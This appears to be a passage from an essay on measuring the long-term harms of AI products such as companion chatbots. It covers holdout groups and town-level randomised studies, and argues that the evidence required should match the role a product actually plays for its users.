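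The feature may change who responds to the survey, which could bias the results when so few people answer. Three months is also too short to detect a harm that takes two years to appear. The company could keep a small group on the old version for longer, much as Instagram did for its user survey, and continue to compare them with everyone else after the feature's full release.

Randomising individual users doesn't work for harms that also reach people without the product, such as damage to public debate. The company would have to release the product in some towns and hold it back in others, which requires a larger sample because people in the same town resemble one another. If each town has 1,000 participants and the similarity between residents is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the study needs about 69,000 people per group, or 69 towns, instead of 6,300 people.

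Li and colleagues argue instead that the amount of evidence should depend on the role a product plays. A spreadsheet converter doesn't need a long-term study of its users, but a company that sells a companion or a personal adviser should have evidence about repeated use. Providers would have to state which patterns of use they tested, on whom and for how long, but they wouldn't have to prove that every long-term harm is absent. They could try out reversible safeguards while waiting for better evidence.

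This is a sensible division of effort, but it needs a rule for deciding what role a product plays. Otherwise, a company could avoid the stricter standard by describing its chatbot as a general assistant, even if millions of people used it as a therapist. The company's own analysis of conversations could show how people use the product. If a substantial number of users return week after week for personal advice, the product is a personal adviser for them.
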